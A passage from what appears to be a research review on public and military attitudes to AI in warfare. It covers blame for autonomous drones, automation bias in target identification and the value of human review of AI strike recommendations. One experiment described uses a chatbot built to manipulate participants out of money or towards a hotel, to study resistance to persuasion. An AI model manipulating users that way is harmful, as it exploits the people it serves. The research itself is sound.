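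Bigman and Gray ran a stronger test by changing how they described the minds of both a human and a machine, then measuring whether acceptance changed too. They described the human, Colonel Jones, to different people as more or less able to think, and more or less able to feel. People found him a more acceptable decision-maker when he was described as better able to think (3.27 against 2.71) and better able to feel (3.24 against 2.76).

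Making a machine seem to have feelings did less to make it acceptable. In an experiment with 240 people, a medical computer either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that two effects cancelled out, with some participants finding the machine better qualified and others finding it eerie. If so, both predictions about a human-like AI are partly right. But a score of 1.95 out of 5 means that few participants believed the computer had feelings, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a machine they thought could feel.

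*‘That’s just weird’*, a 2025 interview study, reports that some experts on autonomous vehicles objected to machines making fatal decisions because machines lack emotion, empathy or a moral compass. One of them also thought that a machine with a moral compass would be "just weird", so giving machines one would probably not satisfy that person.

Reliability increased acceptance of the medical computer more than feelings did, but only when participants compared it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Among participants who read about only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. The drone accuracy experiments described earlier always showed participants the two drones side by side, so they may overstate how much accuracy would matter to people asked about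 an autonomous weapon alone.

Other research gives clearer evidence for the reluctance than for the explanation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) lists several studies in which people hesitated to let an algorithm make decisions that affected someone else. Those studies mostly involved money rather than lives, and the list doesn't establish that people hesitated because the algorithm lacked a mind.

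*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) points out that people object to only some decisions by machines. In research it describes, people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, yet they accepted it when either a human or a robot nurse disobeyed orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. If people thought that a machine without a mind could never make a moral decision, they should have objected to the disobedient robot too. People may care most about a machine's lack of a mind when it uses force on someone, which would make it relevant to weapons, but the studies did not test this directly.

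### Blame for the pilot and the machine

People who won't let a machine decide may still have views on what it should decide. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile can kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but it may also kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. In the first study, 720 people read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launched the missile or cancelled the strike.

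Many participants rejected the idea that the machine could do right or wrong, with comments such as "it's a machine". They made up 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. The researchers excluded them, so the results describe only people willing to judge a machine morally. Most of those excluded gave the machine little or no blame.

Among those who remained, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. The order reversed for the two machines, which 20% thought were wrong to cancel and 28% thought were wrong to launch. Blame followed the same pattern, which appeared again in a second study comparing the pilot with an AI. The effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

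This could mean that people hold machines to a different norm, for instance that a machine should be slower to kill. To check, Malle and colleagues asked participants what the pilot, drone or AI should do before telling them what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should and 80% said the drone should. So participants applied the same norm to all three, as Malle and Scheutz's later summary of the research concludes.

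Malle and colleagues think people judged the pilot and the machines differently because they accepted different excuses. The approved order gives a pilot an excuse for launching and makes cancelling an act of defiance. Participants seem to have seen the machines as outside the chain of command, so the order neither excused a launch nor made cancelling worse. A third study partly supported this explanation. When the researchers mostly dropped the word "autonomous" from the drone's description, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points on a 100-point scale to 8.5, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

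The story had already put the AI in charge, so agreeing that it should launch the strike doesn't show support for letting AI make such decisions. The findings are more relevant to how the public would react after a strike. If people don't excuse a machine for following orders, a government that uses an autonomous weapon may lose a defence that the public accepts from pilots.

Perceived agency also affects how people judge accidents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 625 British participants judged nine incidents, including a driver who swerves and injures a pedestrian and a police officer who points a weapon at a suspect. Each participant read that the main character, Alice, was a human or one of four kinds of machine, with high or low agency and high or low experience. They rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong her actions were. On scales from 0 to 1, the researchers fitted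 the equation

wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention + constant.

| Alice is | a | b | c | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| A machine with high agency | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.198 |
| A machine with low agency | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.198 |

For a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0, the predicted wrongness is 0.32 for a human, 0.37 for a machine with high agency and 0.50 for a machine with low agency. People judged the low-agency machine mostly by the damage and gave less weight to its lack of intention. This may be one reason why they tolerate human errors more readily than machine errors. It also suggests that an accidental killing would hurt public opinion of a weapon more if people thought of it as a mere calculator than if they thought it could plan.

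The estimated effect of experience changed direction between two versions of the analysis, so it is unclear from the experiment whether experience has an effect.

### An assistant called Corion

The experiments so far concern whether a particular decision-maker is acceptable or blameworthy. Janet Pauketat and three colleagues studied effects on people's policy preferences. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information.

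Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, could turn itself on at any time and, after a cool breeze, had stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion was sentient and had felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The comparison groups read that it lacked these capacities. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion had one capacity, both or neither.

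Participants then answered questions about AI in general, none of which mentioned weapons, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three measured how threatening they found AI, including whether it may harm future generations. Three measured support for bans on advanced AI, including "a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans" and a ban on developing sentient AI.

The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

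| Experiment | Autonomy on threat | Autonomy on bans | Sentience on threat | Sentience on bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | +0.28 | +0.12, not significant | – | – |
| 2 (256 people) | – | – | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 (741 people) | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 (1,451 people) | +0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening every time it was tested, though the effect was smaller in the largest experiment, and it never significantly changed support for bans. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment and lowered it in another, and its effects on perceived threat were also inconsistent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the third experiment may have differed from the second because it took place after ChatGPT's release, or because it explicitly labelled autonomy and sentience as separate things.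 They removed the labels for the fourth experiment, and sentience had no effect on support for bans.

The descriptions were strong enough to change how people saw Corion. In the first experiment, reading that Corion was autonomous raised its perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale and its perceived mind by almost one and a half standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across people's reactions (0.90 versus 0.70). That average mostly reflects how much mind people saw in Corion, so it doesn't mean that sentience had more influence on what people wanted.

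Zhang and colleagues mention a model of stereotypes in which people fear whatever seems competent but cold, such as killer robots. On that model, an autonomous AI should be less frightening if it can feel. But in the third and fourth experiments, an autonomous Corion raised perceived threat by about as much whether or not it had feelings.

People who felt more threatened by AI were also more in favour of bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. This is consistent with fear creating demand for regulation, and the experiments don't rule that out, although they raised fear without detectably raising demand. If the correlation were entirely causal, a rise in threat of 0.24 would raise support for bans by only about 0.12, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with 741 people. The fourth experiment had enough participants to make an effect of autonomy much larger than 0.1 unlikely.

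The bans also had little to do with Corion. Someone alarmed by an office assistant that sets its own goals has no obvious reason to ban AI-enhanced humans. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a policy much more closely related to the robot. People might likewise respond to an autonomous weapon by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons.

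The evidence so far suggests that seeing a mind in AI changes how threatened people feel and how they assign blame more reliably than it changes what they want governments to do. Neither prediction about a more human-like AI has clear support. People did not accept the talking medical computer significantly more when it had feelings, and Corion's autonomy frightened people without making them want more bans. To answer the question for military AI, researchers would have to describe the same autonomous weapon to different groups as having more or less of a mind, then ask whether they support a treaty.

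### Do soldiers and officials do it too?

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that the people who use military AI will also treat it as human. He relies on a psychological theory that people humanise things for three reasons: they know more about humans than about machines, they need to predict what a thing will do, and they lack company. All three should apply strongly to soldiers who are isolated, under stress, and dependent for survival on a machine they don't understand.

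Johnson thinks soldiers may trust a humanised system too much and check its work less, or blame it when something goes wrong. Johnson also thinks they may come to believe their machine "team-mates" deserve more protection than enemy soldiers do. One finding about Corion gives this a little support, since participants who read that it was autonomous thought that AI deserved better treatment. But thinking a robot deserves respect is very different from valuing it above a human being.

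Officials have used humanising language too. A European steering group on drones wrote in 2013 that citizens would expect drones to behave as ethically as humans. In 2012, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing proper rules of engagement. These documents show that officials discuss the idea, but not that it has changed any decision.

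Most of the rest is conjecture. Johnson calls much of his discussion "conceptual and speculative", and draws mainly on civilian studies of robots because few unclassified military studies exist. He says the evidence that humanising AI leads to riskier behaviour and accidents is anecdotal and doesn't justify prohibiting human-like designs.

Some of the effects Johnson predicts could also run in the opposite direction. In the 2023 article, he argues that soldiers who hold an AI responsible may feel less responsible themselves. In *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (2024), he adds that human-like behaviour by the AI might instead make its designers and human partners seem more responsible. He also worries that remote warfare will teach soldiers to see the enemy as objects, but cites evidence that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets and suffer lasting mental health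 problems.

If the theory behind his argument is right, soldiers should humanise military AI more than the public does, because people answering a poll don't need to predict what a drone will do next and don't want its company. His most testable claim is that soldiers will trust these systems too much, but they could do that without seeing them as minds. An officer who thinks of targeting software as a calculator could accept its recommendations just as readily.

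## Do people defer to machine advice on targets?

People can say they distrust AI and still follow its advice, so opinion polls can't show how they respond to that advice. Few Americans say AI is free of error, but some may act as if it were when software marks an aircraft as hostile. Researchers study this by giving people a task, letting a machine advise them and recording whether they change their minds.

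### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented only people in cities.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by features such as its tail and wing tips. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they could not see the whole aircraft and had only ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds.

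After a participant's first answer, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the original or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

The advice was randomly right or wrong, so the task can reveal two opposite errors. Participants show automation bias if, for example, they correctly call an aircraft friendly but switch to enemy because the algorithm wrongly says so. They show algorithm aversion if they call an enemy aircraft friendly and keep that answer after the algorithm correctly identifies it as an enemy.

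People don't seem to trust machine advice blindly. They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they received advice, and a well-tested human adviser persuaded them most often. Among advisers still in training, the algorithm persuaded people more often than the human did, perhaps because people thought a half-trained analyst was more likely to make mistakes.

Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake either. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. They seem to have sensed this. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of those who got every round right.

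### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of the algorithm, people who knew a little to be too impressed by it, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. To test this, they scored each participant on familiarity with AI (such as reading about it in the news), experience (such as using it or writing code) and knowledge (two quiz questions). The table shows the estimated probability that someone changed their answer after getting an algorithm's advice.

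| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction. Horowitz and Kahn compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

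The evidence is weaker at the expert end, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The table also counts changes to both right and wrong answers, so it shows how much people relied on the algorithm rather than how often it misled them. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice looked at cases where the algorithm's advice led them to correct a mistake or make a new one. About half of these changes were corrections among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among people with a lot. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad.

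Among the same participants, about 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, 43% called it dangerous and 36% called it sinister. Someone who considers AI accurate but dangerous has reason both to take its advice on identifying an aircraft and to oppose letting it fire.

### Future officers

The public won't check targets in a war. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers analyzed errors only in the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

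| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the algorithm's advice when it was wrong. The percentages in the last row are higher than the 9.0% and 3.9% because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong, about half the total. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the public's. The margins of error are wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but don't overlap.

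The figures for rejecting right advice almost certainly overstate algorithm aversion. Taken at face value, they suggest that aversion is far more common than automation bias and that military training doesn't reduce it. But Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they change their answer to match it, so someone who correctly calls an aircraft friendly, hears the algorithm agree and keeps the answer seems to count as having rejected right advice. The totals are hard to explain any other way. The advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that they refused right advice almost every time, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help.

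By the same arithmetic, if the algorithm was right in half of the rounds, the cadets switched to a right answer about 30 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The public switched to a right answer about 80 times and to a wrong one 143 times. These estimates could be off by ten or twenty, but they suggest that the advice helped the cadets slightly more often than it misled them, while the public was misled more often than helped.

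The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they read about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of rounds with one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with both (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but more sceptical of its accuracy. Among the cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

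Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training probably explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and people who choose a military academy may have been more careful to begin with. The cadets volunteered from one compulsory course for a small amount of course credit, and 55% of those invited didn't complete the survey. They all attended an American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

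Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The task may not require such knowledge, but three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made anybody more sceptical of an algorithm. Surveying the public again would make the comparison fairer. The task also tested only whether people took wrong actions that a machine recommended, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a threat the machine had missed.

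### Advice about whether to kill

In the aircraft task, a careful person could often check the algorithm's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people can't check it, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

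In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on every photograph marked enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot told them whether it agreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In fact it did not analyse the images, and it disagreed half the time whether or not they were right.

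| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their own first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than chance when the robot disagreed with their answers. When it agreed, people in both groups almost never changed their answers.

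The robot's appearance made little difference. Students were no more likely to give in to a life-size humanoid in the room than to the same robot on a screen. Online, a talking humanoid changed people's answers in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. These results give only slight support to Johnson's worry that soldiers will trust a system too much because they see it as human. People who thought the robot more intelligent gave in more often, and online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale).

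Deferring to the robot was reasonable given that belief, but participants had no evidence for it, since nobody told them how often the robot was right. The researchers didn't test a human adviser giving equally random advice, so the experiments can't show whether people would have trusted a person less. The researchers say the task bears no resemblance to how armies identify targets. The participants were ordinary people trying hard to remember a symbol, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100.

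Their uncertainty probably explains why they gave in so much more often than people in the aircraft task, who could look at a tail and a wing tip and dispute the algorithm's answer. These participants had only their memory of a photograph that had flashed past. Those who kept their first answer after the robot objected had been more confident in it from the start.

Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist a bad recommendation to harm someone more than a bad recommendation to hold back. This offers only a little reassurance about civilians, because many participants still fired on people they had first identified as allies.

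### Does the pattern hold among professionals?

The strongest evidence against widespread deference comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

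This sample is much more like the people who approve strikes than students or cadets are, and the study directly contradicts the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It can't rule out deference in war, though, because people answering a researcher's questions have no commander waiting for targets and no queue of further recommendations to get through.

Research outside the military also finds that people defer less when they are experts in the task. The 2025 review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their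 work. The few studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the design of the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

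All three differ greatly between a survey and a command post. An officer who will face an inquiry over a wrong strike has a strong reason to check the machine's advice, but an interface that requires a form to reject a target and one click to approve it encourages approval. Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors who became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after working with it for three months.

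People can rely on a machine too much in one way and too little in another. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. A targeting officer could likewise skim the evidence because the software seems confident, then overrule the software on a hunch.

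People may also take a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser on a command simulation for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

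The robot was as persuasive as the human, but advice from either may explain little of the change in the cadets' answers. All the cadets first answered without advice, but no group answered twice without it, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

People can be harder to sway when the stakes are real. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People know how much they want to keep, but deference is probably strongest on factual questions they feel unable to answer, such as what a blurred photograph shows. Identifying a target is often such a question.

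### Rejecting the weapon and taking its advice

None of these experiments reports whether the people who followed a machine's advice supported or opposed autonomous weapons. But opposing these weapons is common, and so is deferring to a machine when unsure, so many people probably do both.

People who defer to a machine in a target-identification task aren't necessarily contradicting what they tell pollsters. They can believe that only a person should have the authority to kill and still think a machine is better at identifying what is in a picture. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* found that participants discussing military AI made the same distinction, consistently separating AI that helps with a decision from AI that makes it.

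The distinction between machine advice and machine decisions is clear in principle but can disappear in practice. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that machines must never decide who dies. She later joins the army, and software reports with 94% confidence that a truck carries a rocket launcher. She can't make out the cargo, so she approves the strike based on the software's assessment. She believes she has kept to her principle, because she made the decision. But if she would have accepted any assessment the software gave, its output determined the outcome.

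An operator may not notice that she is deferring to a machine, because deferring feels like being persuaded. Holbrook's online participants became slightly more confident, on average, after changing their answer to match the robot's. An operator who deferred in this way could truthfully say she believed the target was valid.

Folk models of AI can help explain this. Someone who thinks of AI as a mind with its own aims may be wary of an autonomous weapon but treat a box that software draws around a truck as a simple measurement. Researchers could test this by asking people to estimate a targeting system's accuracy before it advises them, then checking whether those estimates predict how often they defer to it.

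### What a human in the loop is worth

Most Americans want a human to make the final decision on lethal force. This may be partly because two judgments seem safer than one, as when a doctor and a machine read the same scan. But a second judgment adds safety only if the human can disagree with the machine.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of which are civilian homes. A reviewer working alone would recognise seven of the ten, roughly the success rate of Holbrook's students before they heard from the robot. If she defers to the software in two-thirds of their disagreements, she stops only about two of the ten strikes on homes. If she defers in one in ten, she stops about six, but the law could describe her as a human in the loop in either case.

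A more independent reviewer with imperfect judgment will also reject some valid targets. The crew of the USS Vincennes overruled a machine that was right and killed everyone aboard an airliner. Reviewers need to reject the machine's advice at the right times, which the West Point cadets did better than the public.

More accurate software could make the human check weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to look hard at the next one. Fewer civilians might still die overall, because the software would make fewer mistakes. But the human check would add little protection beyond the software itself, even if voters believed it was a second safeguard.

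Speed adds to the difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that decision-support systems increase the scale and pace of attacks as well as shaping how people respond to a recommendation. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises drones and has to choose quickly from a list of targets. The pilot could fail to notice that the AI had wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

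The reviewer's psychology only partly explains a bad strike. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems contributed to three deaths. An automated system made an error, and the organisation's practice was to default to the automated settings. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants, had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a stricter confidence threshold would have made more difference than a more sceptical operator.

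A policy could therefore require human approval without giving people the control they want. Pollsters who ask whether a person should approve each strike don't ask how long that person should have, what evidence the person should see, or what happens to an officer who often refuses. Armies could improve the check by requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or by showing it only if they ask, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Training may also help, and the cadets' results are encouraging. A later section discusses whether training corrects people's beliefs.

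Kahn and colleagues note that a May 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for measures to detect and reduce automation bias. But the group's mandate concerns autonomous weapons, and *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to also address the software that advises human decision-makers. A treaty that banned only weapons acting alone would still let an army use a system whose operators approve everything it proposes.

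An approval rate can't show whether operators are deferring to the machine's advice. An operator who never rejects a target may be using excellent software or may have stopped checking the targets. To tell the difference, an army would have to slip false targets into the list during exercises and count how many the operator caught.

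## What corrects mistaken beliefs, and what correction does to support

An army can teach its operators where software fails by hiding false targets in an exercise, but voters get no such practice. Their beliefs about military AI depend mostly on what other people tell them. Better information will change their support or opposition only if those views rest partly on a mistake.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, separate opinions that information could change from those it could not. A voice bot interviewed fifteen students at an American university about their use of AI, and the students then discussed the experience with a human researcher. Some of their judgments rested on mistaken beliefs about the bot. One student thought it followed a script and concluded that such bots suit standardised interviews, although the bot had improvised most of what it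 said. Another assumed that an algorithm must be neutral. The researchers call these beliefs corrigible, because a better description of the bot could correct them.

Other students objected to what it means to have a machine conduct an interview. One thought that a company using a bot to interview job applicants would leave them with "a bad taste in their mouth". Another took it as a sign that nobody had found time to sit down with them. An accurate account of how the bot works wouldn't answer these objections, because they are about the employer. Zhang and colleagues only sorted what the students said and did not try correcting anyone's beliefs, so their study doesn't test this distinction.

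It is still useful for weapons. Suppose one person says of an autonomous drone, "It will kill the wrong people more often than a pilot would," and another says, "Nobody should die because a program picked them."

The objection that autonomous weapons would make errors is a prediction that tests could support or refute, but no public record settles whether it is true. The objection to a program choosing whom to target would hold even if the program never made an error, but it applies only when a program makes the choice. Many people confuse autonomous weapons with drones whose operators approve each strike. Someone who learned that a particular drone needed such approval might stop objecting to that drone but still object to programs choosing targets.

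Some objections are predictions about what the army will do, rather than claims about the machine or the meaning of delegation. For example, a person may expect the army to launch more strikes once it needs no pilots. Facts about the software won't change this person's mind, but the army's record and rules might.

Correction can also reduce support. The student who thought the bot followed a script approved of it for some interviews because of that mistake. Similarly, a voter may favour targeting software because they believe a computer can't be prejudiced, then turn against it after learning that it can pick up prejudices from its training data.

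### Short videos

The companion video tested by Chen and colleagues led viewers to see language models as having more of a mind. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the models 2.76 on average across the 40 mental capacities, compared with 2.40 from other participants. The gap was wider for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings of bodily capacities did not change. Viewers also gave higher average ratings to the 35 capacities that the video does not refer to, so they had drawn some conclusions of their own.

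The machine and tool videos left these ratings unchanged but changed how people felt about the models. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). People who watched the machine video felt more positive about the models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48).

Telling people that AI is only a machine may therefore make them like it more. If goodwill towards AI carries over to its military uses, as the nine-country survey suggests, this message could raise support for military AI even without mentioning the military. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not ask about policy.

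The follow-up nine months later used new participants, so it shows that the result holds for other people but not whether the change lasts. Experiments with the invented assistant Corion suggest that even a lasting change might have little effect on what people want from governments.

### Lessons in how AI works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough lesson on 274 American adults. About half played the part of a language model in training. They guessed the next word in a text, imitated model answers to questions and chose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward, while the screen showed how well they were doing. The others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

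Participants who played the game scored an average of 55.2 out of 70 for AI literacy, against 51.4 for those who watched the video. Participants rated themselves, so the difference may reflect confidence as much as knowledge. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups. The researchers suggest this was because the game and the video both discussed AI's limitations.

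Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a certain hotel. The chatbot succeeded less often with people who had played the game than with people who had watched the history video (odds ratio 0.58). If it had persuaded half of the video group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. The researchers measured the effects on the same day and did not study opinions on policy.

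The fall in trust fits other evidence that knowing more about AI can make people less keen on it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, including a comparison of 27 countries and a survey of undergraduates about using AI for their assignments. People who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Of 301 people asked to guess, 64% thought that those who knew more would want to use AI more. All 36 senior executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

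Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, and awe makes people want to use it, while someone who knows that the program matches patterns is less impressed. If they are right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculating or sensing temperature. In the study that tested this, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to let it do such tasks.

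People who knew more about AI thought it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, but they were less eager to use it for tasks that seem to need a person. The researchers measured knowledge rather than teaching it, so these results may reflect other ways in which people who are drawn to study AI differ from those who are not.

None of the seven studies was about weapons, but the reversal suggests that learning how AI works might change people's views of different weapons in different ways. People might become more willing to let a weapon home in on a radar signal, which looks like a measurement, and less willing to let one judge whether a man with his hands half raised is surrendering, because the weapon would no longer seem to understand what it sees. If so, a literacy campaign would lead people to distinguish more between weapons, and its effect on a poll about "autonomous weapons"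 would depend on which weapon respondents imagined. This kind of knowledge differs from familiarity with AI, which was associated with support for driverless cars but not for weapons.

### Knowing that it is a machine

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) doubt that technical knowledge can stop people from treating AI as a mind. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, they argue that humans evolved a tendency to detect agency, that social cues trigger it most strongly, and that nobody can switch it off at will. They compare the effect to placebo pills that help patients who know the pills contain no drug.

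The researchers describe this with the Garland test, named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*. A system passes if a user thinks it is conscious while knowing that it is artificial. In a stronger version, the user also understands the technology reasonably well. They add an "anti-Garland" test, in which the system keeps denying that it is conscious and the user concludes that it is conscious and lying.

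The cited evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people who knew that AI had written a message found it no less persuasive. In another, children who learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities saw it as less human in some respects and trusted it less on some measures, but felt just as close to it.

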